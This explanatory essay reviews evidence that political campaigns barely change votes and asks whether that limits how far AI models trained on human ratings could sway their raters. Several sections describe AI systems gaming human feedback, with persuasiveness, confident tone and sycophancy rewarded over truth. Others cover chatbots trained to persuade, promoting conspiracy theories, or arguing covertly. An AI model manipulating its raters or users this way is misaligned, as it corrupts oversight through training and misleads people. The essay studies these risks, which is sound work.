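# Small persuasion effects in politics and the limits of AI persuasion

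## How persuasion is measured and how human ratings train AI

Persuasion researchers measure how much a message changes what people think or do. In dozens of randomized experiments on real political campaigns, letters, phone calls, doorstep conversations and advertisements had little influence on which candidate people chose in a general election. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, put the best estimate of the effect at zero.

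Some people argue that because well-funded campaigns barely move voters, people are hard to persuade, and an AI system could only slightly sway the people who judge its work. Whether they are right matters because developers train AI systems partly on human ratings. If a system could persuade its raters to approve bad answers, training would reward it for doing so.

There are three main views of this inference. The first is that the limit comes from the audience, so it applies to any persuader, however skilled. The second is that the campaign results come from the conditions of a general election, in which voters know each candidate's party, have already heard most of the arguments and see each message only briefly. The third is that persuasion effects are small but still matter, because training a model on human approval can enlarge them.

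### The persuasion effect

A persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion or choice, measured in percentage points, between people randomly assigned to receive a message and people in a control group. Suppose researchers randomly assign 500 people to get a leaflet supporting a ballot measure and another 500 to get a leaflet about something else. A week later, 46% of the first group support the measure, compared with 40% of the control group, so the persuasion effect is 6 percentage points.

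The study needs a control group because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the leaflet. If the researcher had only surveyed the leaflet group before and after, a news story that week could have caused the whole change. Some control groups also do something that closely resembles the treatment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with an AI system about a neutral topic, so that chatting itself could not explain the result. A study of effects this small also needs thousands of participants, because with 500 people in each group the margin of error is about six points either way.

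Among people who received a message and were not already convinced, the persuasion rate is the share who changed their choice because of it. In the example, 60 of every 100 people would not have supported the measure without the leaflet, and the leaflet persuaded 6 of them, a rate of 10%. If only half the group read the leaflet, those 6 came from 30 unconvinced readers, and the rate is 20%. The same experiment can therefore sound weak or fairly strong depending on which figure someone quotes.

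A ten-point change in one study also isn't necessarily the same as a ten-point change in another, because studies measure agreement differently. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked people to rate their agreement with a statement on a percentage scale and compared the average ratings. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used a five-point scale and, for their simplest results, counted anyone who agreed at all as a supporter. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement counts as one more supporter under the second method, but their rating rises only modestly under the first.

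### Survey experiments and field experiments

In a survey experiment, people who have agreed to take part see a message in a questionnaire and answer questions about it minutes later. For example, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), participants from an online panel either watched a short campaign video or exchanged messages with a chatbot, typically for seven turns, and gave their opinion immediately afterwards. In a field experiment, people receive the message in their ordinary lives. They may throw away a leaflet or not answer the door, and the researcher measures their opinions or votes days or weeks later.

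Survey experiments usually find larger effects than field experiments. The size of the gap is hard to measure because the two kinds of study also tend to differ in topic, audience and date. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, removed most of those differences. They drew 12,000 registered voters from one Florida county and split them at random. Half were invited to a university computer laboratory, where a treatment group read four stories from the local newspaper and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other half, a treatment group got a free Sunday subscription to the same newspaper, and everyone received the questionnaire by post. The laboratory arm shares the main features of a survey experiment, since the treatment group was certain to see the stories and answered questions immediately afterwards.

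The stories criticized the state's governor and his budget plans. None mentioned President Obama, so the last row below serves as a check.

| Share of respondents who... | Laboratory: control → stories | Field: control → newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| approve of the governor | 32% → 23% | 26% → 27% |
| name the state budget as the most important issue | 23% → 33% | 20% → 20% |
| want property and business tax cuts | 38% → 25% | 30% → 27% |
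| approve of President Obama | 67% → 66% | 67% → 68% |

Across all 17 questions, effects averaged about 3 points larger in the laboratory than in the field. The gap was widest on questions closely tied to the stories. But on one question, about spending cuts versus tax rises, only the field group showed a clear effect. The samples were modest, with 417 people in the laboratory and 1,135 returned questionnaires in the field.

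Jerit and her co-authors give three reasons to expect the gap. First, laboratory participants have the text in front of them and little else to do, while people who get a newspaper at home have many other things to attend to. The field figures also count every household that was due to get the paper, whether or not anyone read it. Second, laboratory participants know they are being studied, which makes them more attentive and may lead them to guess what the researcher is looking for. Third, they answer questions immediately after reading the text.

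The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, since a person must receive a message before accepting it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because participants are given the message. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of getting people to receive one. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. The researchers also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their informed guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, so all of them expected the effect to be much smaller.

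### Decay, and what a ceiling would limit

Decay is the shrinking of a persuasion effect over time. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with an AI system remained after one month. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. On a broader index of three related questions, more than half of the effect remained, so the speed of decay depends on the outcome measured. For campaign contact more than two months before an election, Kalla and Broockman report an average effect of 2.1 points in studies that measured it immediately and −0.6 points in those that measured it later. Neither average is statistically distinguishable from zero.

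Partly because persuasion decays, a claim that it has a "ceiling", an upper limit on how far a persuader can move people, should specify whether the limit applies to a single exposure, lasting change in a person, or change across a whole population. These limits can differ greatly. In the tuition experiment, one conversation moved support by 13 points, of which 5 lasted. The researchers then estimated what would happen if their Meta advertisement reached 130 million American adults. About 1.1 million people would have a substantive conversation, and about 57,000, less than 0.05% of the audience, would change sides, counting a changed policy opinion as a vote. A reader who saw only this population figure might think people are almost impossible to persuade, despite the much larger immediate effect of a conversation.

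Each of these numbers measures what a particular persuader achieved with a particular method, not the most that persuasion could achieve. Showing that a better method would also fail requires further argument. It is also unknown whether the effects of repeated messages add up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that some effects of a single partisan news item lasted more than a week, but they concluded that testing repeated exposure properly would need impractically large samples.

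People paid to rate AI outputs are in much the same position as participants in a survey experiment. Their task is to read the text, so nobody has to compete for their attention. They judge it within minutes, and their judgment stays in the training data even if they would change their minds a month later. Small campaign effects therefore have little bearing on these raters if the effects are small because voters never received the message or soon forgot it. A limit on how much a single exposure to a message can persuade someone would be relevant to them.

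### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as the dominant method for aligning language models with human values. Training starts with a model that can already write fluent answers and proceeds in three steps.

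First, annotators (people whose judgments become training data) read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers collect many of these choices.

Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

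P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of answers A and B. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because the formula depends only on the gap. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of 3 predicts about 95% for A.

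Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer the rewards from known choices. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave A a 73% probability, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Choices that the model considered unlikely therefore change the rewards more.

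In the last step, the original model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

expected reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

where the distance is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The second term keeps the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward. The number β sets the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training favours outputs with a high predicted reward: a larger β makes drifting cheaper. There is also a method that leaves the model unchanged. A developer can sample several answers, score them all and show the user only the best, in which case more samples mean more pressure.

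This procedure does not record whether an answer is true. The reward model learns whatever tends to win comparisons, which can include persuasiveness. Suppose a confident tone raises an answer's share of choices from 50% to 54% against an equally good rival. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this 4-point persuasion effect into a reward gap of 0.16 in favour of confidence, which further training can then amplify.

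A reward model can even be trained specifically for persuasion. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. They had AI systems draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the largest predicted shift. This made two openly available models about 2.3 points more persuasive.

### Where human ratings stand in 2026

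Developers do not need annotators for every task. Tests can check computer code, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, so the reward can depend directly on correctness. As Shapira and colleagues point out, if such a reward favours wrong answers, someone has specified the check badly. A reward learned from preferences has no such outside standard, and a consistent bias in it reflects a bias in the ratings. Rewards for advice, essays and answers to political questions are mostly learned this way.

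For such tasks, AI judges now do much of the scoring in published training methods, often using human choices as the standard. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a system in which one component writes a list of criteria for each request and another scores answers against it. Training adjusts both so that the scores rank the answers in the same order people did. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies how to evaluate websites, compares an off-the-shelf language model with a reward model trained by the Bradley-Terry method. It uses agreement with human judges to measure how well the off-the-shelf model predicts preferences.

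AI judges can also replace human labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a designated "gold-standard" judge sets the preferences, other AI judges learn to match them, and those judges then guide the training of further models. How commercial developers combine these sources is harder to establish. Hackenburg and colleagues called the methods that leading companies apply after initial training "opaque".

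## Evidence that campaigns rarely change votes

The idea that campaigns persuade hardly anyone predates the experiments that now support it. The "minimal effects" thesis, as scholars call it, holds that campaigns mostly reinforce the loyalties voters already have. *The People's Choice* (1948), a study by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet of how voters make up their minds during a presidential campaign, helped to establish it. Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* followed in 1960. Later researchers largely abandoned the thesis, and the political scientist Gary Jacobson wrote in a 2015 review that it had "not survived".

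One common objection was that rival campaigns cancel each other out. If two parties were equally popular and each party's leaflets won over 3% of the other's voters, the vote totals would not change. An observer might conclude that leaflets do nothing, although both sets worked.

Experiments that randomize individual voters can measure a campaign's effect even when the opposing campaign responds. If chance decides which households a canvasser visits, the opposing campaign cannot target those households unless it obtains the list. Its leaflets reach visited and unvisited households alike, so a difference between the two groups must come from the visits. Kalla and Broockman therefore defend a stronger version of the old thesis that campaigns rarely change votes. They argue that campaign contact in general elections has no effect on average, rather than effects that opposing campaigns cancel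 out.

### Contact close to a general election

Kalla and Broockman started with 40 existing studies of mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, television and online advertisements in American elections. Most of the studies were randomized experiments. They also asked on academic mailing lists for anything they had missed, and learned of at least five more experiments that had found no effect and had never been written up. Where they could, they calculated the effect on people the campaign reached, so that unanswered doors would not shrink the estimate.

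Their best guess from these studies is that a campaign persuades about 1 in 800 of the voters it contacts in the last two months of a general election. The most optimistic figure they consider defensible is 1 in 175. Only two studies found a statistically significant effect, about as many as chance and mild publication bias would produce. The average effect was −0.02 percentage points in the experiments that randomized whole precincts, which did not rely on what people told pollsters.

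The evidence was weakest for conversations, which one might expect to persuade best. Eight studies of phone calls and doorstep visits had an average effect of −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organization. Seven were randomized experiments. The other two compared how opinions changed among voters who did and did not get a visit, which is weaker evidence because the two groups' opinions might have changed differently even without the visits.

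The experiments all followed the same steps. Working America first recruited voters to an online survey that covered many subjects in dozens of questions, so that few people would connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited these voters. They opened every conversation the same way until they had found the right person, then delivered either the campaign message or an unrelated one. For the campaign message, they asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they supported, described their organization as independent of the parties, and explained how the candidates' records bore on that issue. Everyone they had spoken to in both groups later received another survey.

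Four of these experiments measured opinions within two months of the 2016 election. Their average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about −0.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2.2 to 1.7. Kalla and Broockman also pooled all the old and new studies of late personal contact and estimated an average effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66). Their estimate for late mail, leaflets and advertisements was 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83).

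Undelivered messages, incompetent canvassers and earlier visits from other canvassers do not explain these results. Someone stood at the voters' doors and delivered the message. During the same election, visits by Working America in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43% more than earlier research on such visits would predict. Most voters had not already heard from other canvassers. Kalla and Broockman's *Online Appendix for The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact* reports an election-day survey in which only 24% of the people Working America had not visited recalled any in-person campaign contact, while 92% recalled television advertisements.

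Forgetting is harder to rule out. In that survey, only 38% of the people Working America had visited recalled an in-person contact. But in Florida and Missouri the researchers surveyed voters soon after the visits and still found no clear effect, with estimates of −2.5 points (−8.2 to 3.2) and 1.3 points (−4.2 to 6.8). Both intervals include effects of several points, so the evidence for a limit on how much a single conversation can persuade comes mainly from the pooled estimates. That evidence also covers only one kind of decision, a choice between candidates whose party the voter knows.

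### Where the same methods worked

Working America had much more success in other elections. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, a visit raised support for its preferred candidate by about 11 points when measured a week later, nearly three times the average in earlier primary experiments. The estimate was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but it was no longer statistically significant. Earlier experiments on primaries and ballot measures had also found clear effects. Most of those contests were competitive, so competition alone cannot explain why persuasion fails in general elections. One difference is that voters in primaries and ballot measures have no party label to follow.

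Canvassers in North Carolina tried to persuade the same voters about four races. They talked to them about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about the race for governor and a nonpartisan seat on the state supreme court. The effects were about −1 percentage point for president, 2 points for the Senate, 4 for governor and 9 for the court. Only the court result was statistically significant. It may be somewhat inflated, because people often answered the follow-up survey at home and some may have had the leaflet in front of them.

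The timing of contact also matters. Four studies measured the effect of early contact and then checked whether it lasted. Three of them also tested the same kind of contact close to the election. The table shows effects on vote choice in percentage points.

| Type of contact and race | Early contact, measured immediately | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
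| Television advertisements, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits, US Senate (Ohio) | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, state legislature (Washington) | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

The immediate effects of early contact are all statistically significant, and none of the other figures are. But early contact does not always work. The Ohio visits in the table began in late August and had almost no effect on the presidential race, and visits in June had almost no effect on the Senate race.

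The last exception concerns "cross-pressured" voters, whose views on some issue conflict with their usual party loyalty. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The group mailed them a correction, which shifted the vote by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). In Ohio in 2016, Working America used its own experimental results to choose which voters to visit, and the later visits appear to have moved the presidential vote by about 2.8 points (0.3 to 5.2), though that estimate comes from a study without random assignment. Kalla and Broockman warn that, among so many null results, these few positive ones could be due to chance. They also looked for larger effects among independents, but their estimate of 4.3 points (−5.4 to 14.0) is too imprecise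 to distinguish from zero or to rule out a large effect.

Kalla and Broockman's evidence has other limits, most of which they list themselves. It does not cover what happens when a candidate changes position or attracts different news coverage. They had few studies of television and online advertising, and most of their own data came from 2016. Almost all the experiments measured the effect of one extra contact, so effects too small to detect individually might add up over a whole campaign. Finally, the experiments tested messages that real campaigns had chosen. Kalla and Broockman point out that researchers on voter turnout found psychological techniques that worked far better than the usual appeals, and they think the same could happen with persuasion.

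### Comparing hundreds of advertisements

A small average effect could hide a few very persuasive messages or very persuadable groups. Field experiments rarely test enough messages to detect this, but survey experiments can.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The experiments ran in 29 weeks between March and November 2016. Each week, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched current campaign advertisements or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement, and then answered a short survey.

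The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by a statistically significant 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and those from outside groups about as well as those from the candidates. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded to a similar degree, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more to pro-Republican ones. The largest favourable effect on opinion in any week was 0.43 scale points, according to the paper's *Errata*, which correct eight figures without changing any conclusions.

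The word "regardless" in the title is a little strong. The researchers estimate that the standard deviation of the true effects on vote choice is 2 points, nearly three times the average effect, so an occasional advertisement might move votes by 4 points. Their test for variation in these effects came close to significance (p = 0.07). They did not find the larger effects in primaries that appear in the field experiments. General-election advertisements had slightly larger effects on opinion of the candidates, though the difference could be due to chance.

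*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used enough data to measure the variation much more precisely. It analysed 617 video advertisements supporting Democratic candidates in 2018 and 2020, which campaigns had tested through a company called Swayable before deciding what to air. The tests comprised 146 experiments on more than 500,000 people. The archive included every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, whatever the result, so publication bias could not inflate the averages.

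In the 2020 presidential race, the average ad moved vote choice by 0.8 points among people surveyed immediately after watching. The average effect was 1.2 points in 2020 races for lower offices and 2.3 points in 2018 races for those offices. The true effects varied across ads, with standard deviations of about 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 points respectively. The 2018 numbers are the least reliable because people in the control group more often said they had no opinion of the candidates, and the analysis excludes those answers.

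In the presidential race, nearly all the advertisements had effects between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. That is a narrow range for professionally made ads that people were certain to see, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in ordinary viewing. Improving the message seems to add little to the effect of a short video about a famous candidate.

Nobody seems to know in advance which message will work better. The researchers had assistants record features of advertisements that consultants and academics consider important, such as anger, testimonials, new facts and production quality. Of 39 comparisons between these features and the advertisements' effects, only one showed the same significant pattern in every election the researchers could check. "Pushier" advertisements did more for a candidate's favourability, but not reliably for votes. Campaigns may therefore be limited partly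 by what they know about persuasion, and not only by how stubborn viewers are.

### Testing whole advertising campaigns

One pollster has compared the usual field experiments to giving some people a single potato chip and then checking whether their health has changed. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) answered this complaint by randomizing an entire advertising programme. Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted voters in five battleground states who seemed persuadable and who followed politics less closely or were less likely to have a degree. Acronym assigned about 1.7 million people to the treatment group and withheld the advertisements from another 288,000. The advertisements appeared on the average treatment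 group member's screen 754 times.

The researchers compared turnout records and found an average effect of −0.06 points (standard error 0.12). The programme seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.036). It could mean that some Trump leaners came to think less of Trump and stayed at home, or only that the advertisements changed people's enthusiasm for voting.

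However, Aggarwal and colleagues did not measure vote choice. Their data would not show a voter switching from Trump to Biden, so the experiment shows that a large amount of advertising barely changed who voted, but not that it failed to change minds. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes in a randomized field experiment with advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times. They estimated with fairly high precision that the advertisements had a small effect on the Democratic vote share at the precinct level.

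Researchers can also study a whole campaign by taking the advertisements away. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, ran an experiment with Meta, which owns both platforms, on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The academics had the final say over the analysis. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, randomly chosen participants saw other advertisements in place of all the political ones. The Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, and the Instagram control group saw about 6.

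Removing all political advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, opinion of Trump, turnout or vote choice. The results rule out turnout effects larger than about 0.7 percentage points and changes in Trump's margin over Biden larger than about 2.7 points. (The paper gives these limits as 0.0069 and 0.027 "percentage points", but the samples were too small for that precision, so the figures must be proportions.) For some Facebook users, the study removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own data about people. Trump's margin rose by 2.7 points in that group, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and removing all political advertisements had no similar effect.

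This null result is weaker evidence about persuasion than the study's size might suggest. Allcott and colleagues show that the parties mainly advertised to their own supporters. Of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook control group saw, 46% were meant to raise donations and only 26% were meant to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than decided voters.

An average can also hide effects on a small group targeted by an advertiser. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier research on digital platforms and concludes that targeted suppression likely lowers turnout. Like the Acronym study, it concerns whether people vote, so it is not evidence that targeted advertisements change which candidate they prefer.

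### How small effects can decide close elections

In a race between two candidates, each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. One of the experiments in Kalla and Broockman's meta-analysis took place partly in a Pennsylvania state house district where the winner led by 28 votes, or 0.12 points. If 15 of the winner's voters had switched, the other candidate would have won. At a rate of one switch per 800 people contacted, a campaign would have needed to contact about 12,000 people, roughly half the number who voted, to switch those 15.

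Low prices can make a weak method worthwhile. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the Facebook and Instagram experiment, $1,000 of advertising produced at most 30 net votes, compared with about 6 for television in earlier research. The true number could be zero, but even a fifth of the maximum would roughly match television.

Small effects may also add up. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. If each further viewing had a similar effect, the total could be large. They could not test this directly, but the advertisements they studied worked about as well in battleground states, where people had already seen many more campaign advertisements. This suggests that additional advertisements may not lose their effect quickly.

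Campaigns can also make several advertisements, test them and air only the best. Hewitt and colleagues simulated this for a typical US Senate race. They assumed that an untested advertisement wins one vote for every $200 spent, and that advertisements' effects vary as much in real viewing, relative to their average, as they do in surveys. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 25,000 votes without testing, and about 15,000 more if it spent the optimal share of its budget, between 10% and 13%, on testing. With $1 million, testing would add only about 1,600 votes, because the campaign could afford fewer tests and less airtime for the best advertisement. The extra votes come from choosing among messages that all have small effects, much as a developer can choose among an AI model's answers by their predicted reward.

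## The argument that audiences limit any persuader, including AI

If campaigns fail because voters are hard to persuade, a more skilled persuader should fail too. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier explains in detail why people might be so resistant. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay apply similar ideas to AI and elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), as they did in a 2023 paper with Mercier.

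### How people judge what they hear

According to Mercier, people have mental mechanisms, which he calls "open vigilance", for judging what others tell them. They check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether good arguments support it, and whether its source is competent and well-intentioned. They therefore need strong arguments or a trusted source to accept a claim that conflicts with their beliefs.

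Mercier's argument is partly evolutionary. If listening to others had mostly misled people, humans would have evolved to stop listening. He therefore thinks people start out sceptical and need reasons to accept a claim. In a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, he writes that changing a resistant mind takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments".

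The mechanisms are "open" because they also let people change their minds quickly. Simon and Altay give the example of the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died, which people believed at once because they trusted the journalists who reported it. Most people also abandon a wrong answer to a logic problem when someone clearly demonstrates the right one. On this account, an AI system could persuade people with good arguments but not with clever wording alone.

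The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict agrees that people resist new ideas by default, but thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation can work. Mercier accepts that people sometimes believe wild rumours or fall for quack medicine, and treats these cases as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. But a system that tries many messages and keeps the successful ones could find such bugs even if they are rare.

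*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesizes that the training that makes AI systems useful may also give them characteristics that bypass people's vigilance. For example, a fluent, patient explanation usually suggests that the speaker knows the subject, but a language model can produce one whether or not its answer is right.

### Four premises about AI and elections

Simon and Altay's case rests partly on what happened in 2024, when many commentators expected AI to disrupt elections. In a study of Indian WhatsApp messages, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages contained AI-generated content. Meta reported that less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections came from AI. These figures show that few people saw AI propaganda, but they don't measure its effect on those who did. Simon and Altay say the evidence rules out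 strong effects on elections but not subtle ones.

Their argument about future elections comes down to four premises.

| Premise | Why a better persuader would gain little | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is scarce | Most people never read or hear the message | The setting |
| Prior beliefs are strong | A message has to compete with long-held loyalties and experience | The mind |
| Trust takes time to build | Better wording does not make an unknown source credible | The mind |
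| Rivals answer back | Opponents, journalists and friends contradict the message | The setting |

Scarce attention limits how many people any persuader can persuade, however good it is. Suppose 1% of the people who see an advertisement for a chatbot talk to it, and it changes the minds of a tenth of them. It would then persuade 1 in 1,000 of the people who saw the advertisement. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would persuade 2 in 1,000, and one that never failed would persuade only 10. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that scarce attention is why AI systems persuade people in studies but have no visible effect on politics. Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter for persuasion by chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but the traditional methods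 are currently easier to scale up.

The premise about prior beliefs has broad support. Simon and Altay cite research showing that people favour their own intuitions over what others tell them, even when they have no reason to think their own are better. In a meta-analysis covering 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people were good at spotting false news and tended to be too sceptical of true news. Simon and Altay also doubt that AI companions will change many political views, because there is little evidence that people adopt the politics of their romantic partners. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because couples tend to share political views from the start, which leaves little to change, and most partners don't set out to convert each other.

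Simon and Altay expect trust in generative AI to grow as the systems become more accurate, so distrust may protect people less in future. In one survey they cite, 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and only 7% used it for this. While trust remains low, repeating claims may not make up for it. People tend to believe claims they have heard before, but this effect disappears when they distrust the source. For example, repeatedly hearing Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

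*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) offers some support for the point about rivals. OpenAI's GPT-4o increased people's belief in conspiracy theories, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the change. The correction worked because the researchers made sure that people received it, and nobody does that in ordinary life. The study also weakens Simon and Altay's hope (2025) that AI might persuade best when the evidence is on its side. GPT-4o could promote falsehoods as well as truths, although it became much less able to promote conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

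More recently, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI models have become very good at changing minds in conversation, but argues that turning this ability into real-world influence may be harder. This position is easier to defend, but it gives less reason to think that someone already reading an AI system's output is hard to persuade.

### Testing the setting against the mind

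Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. In the first, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments moved opinion on the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

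General resistance to persuasion cannot explain both results, because both groups came from the same pool of people and the policy was the same. The quiet chatbot may have failed because the subject rarely came up, or because subtle arguments are weak. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

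This reassurance doesn't extend to annotators, whose job is to read what the system writes. They may not hear from a rival either. An annotator who compares two answers sees some disagreement, but both answers often come from the same model and can share the same error. That leaves two of the four premises, those about the mind, which could still protect annotators who have firm beliefs about the question or some reason to distrust the answer.

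### Single messages from 24 language models

If listeners set the limit, improving the persuader should eventually stop helping. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger language models write more persuasive messages. They used 24 models, ranging in size from one with 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading systems of early 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of 10 American policy issues. The researchers then asked each of 25,982 Americans for their opinion on one issue. Most first read a single message, and a control group read nothing.

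A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Larger models did better, with each doubling of the number of parameters adding about 0.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). Going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters would therefore help as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion. None of the models did significantly better than messages written by people.

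The forecast for still larger models depends on the curve fitted to the data. The best-fitting curve levels off faster than a logarithmic curve and predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Under a power law, which fitted somewhat less well, future models could gain as much as 5 points.

The researchers also found a possible reason for the levelling off. They checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Among the features they examined, which included length, readability and emotional language, only this basic competence reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. After they adjusted for it, model size no longer mattered. The leading models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further on this measure. However, the researchers did not assign competence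 at random, and it may accompany another skill they did not measure.

The effects also varied by issue. In the earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), messages against affirmative action had relatively small effects, and larger models added little. Messages in favour of privatizing veterans' healthcare had much larger effects, and the benefits of model size levelled off more slowly. Any ceiling on a single message's effect is therefore likely to be higher for some issues than for others.

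### Why conversation may have a different limit

The levelling off applies to one short message from a model not trained to persuade. Someone writing 200 words for a stranger has to guess the reader's objections and cannot reply if the guess is wrong. In a conversation, people can state their objections, and the model can answer them, add evidence or try another argument. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves think that larger models may have persuasive abilities they cannot use in a 200-word message.

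Models can also be made more persuasive without making them larger, so the small gains from size don't show that listeners have reached their limit. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a later study of conversations, in which increasing model size again had little effect, but models trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more persuasive than those without that training.

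Conversation does not always help, though. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The benefit of either probably depends on how well the system uses it.

### Untested persuaders and narrow channels

Campaign experiments have tested only human persuaders, so they cannot show what a much more capable persuader would achieve. Centuries of chess between humans likewise could not show how well a computer would play. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass humans at persuasion well before it surpassed them in general intelligence.

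Later evidence has partly filled this gap. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The human experts therefore had not reached whatever limit listeners set on persuasion, at least in a single conversation.

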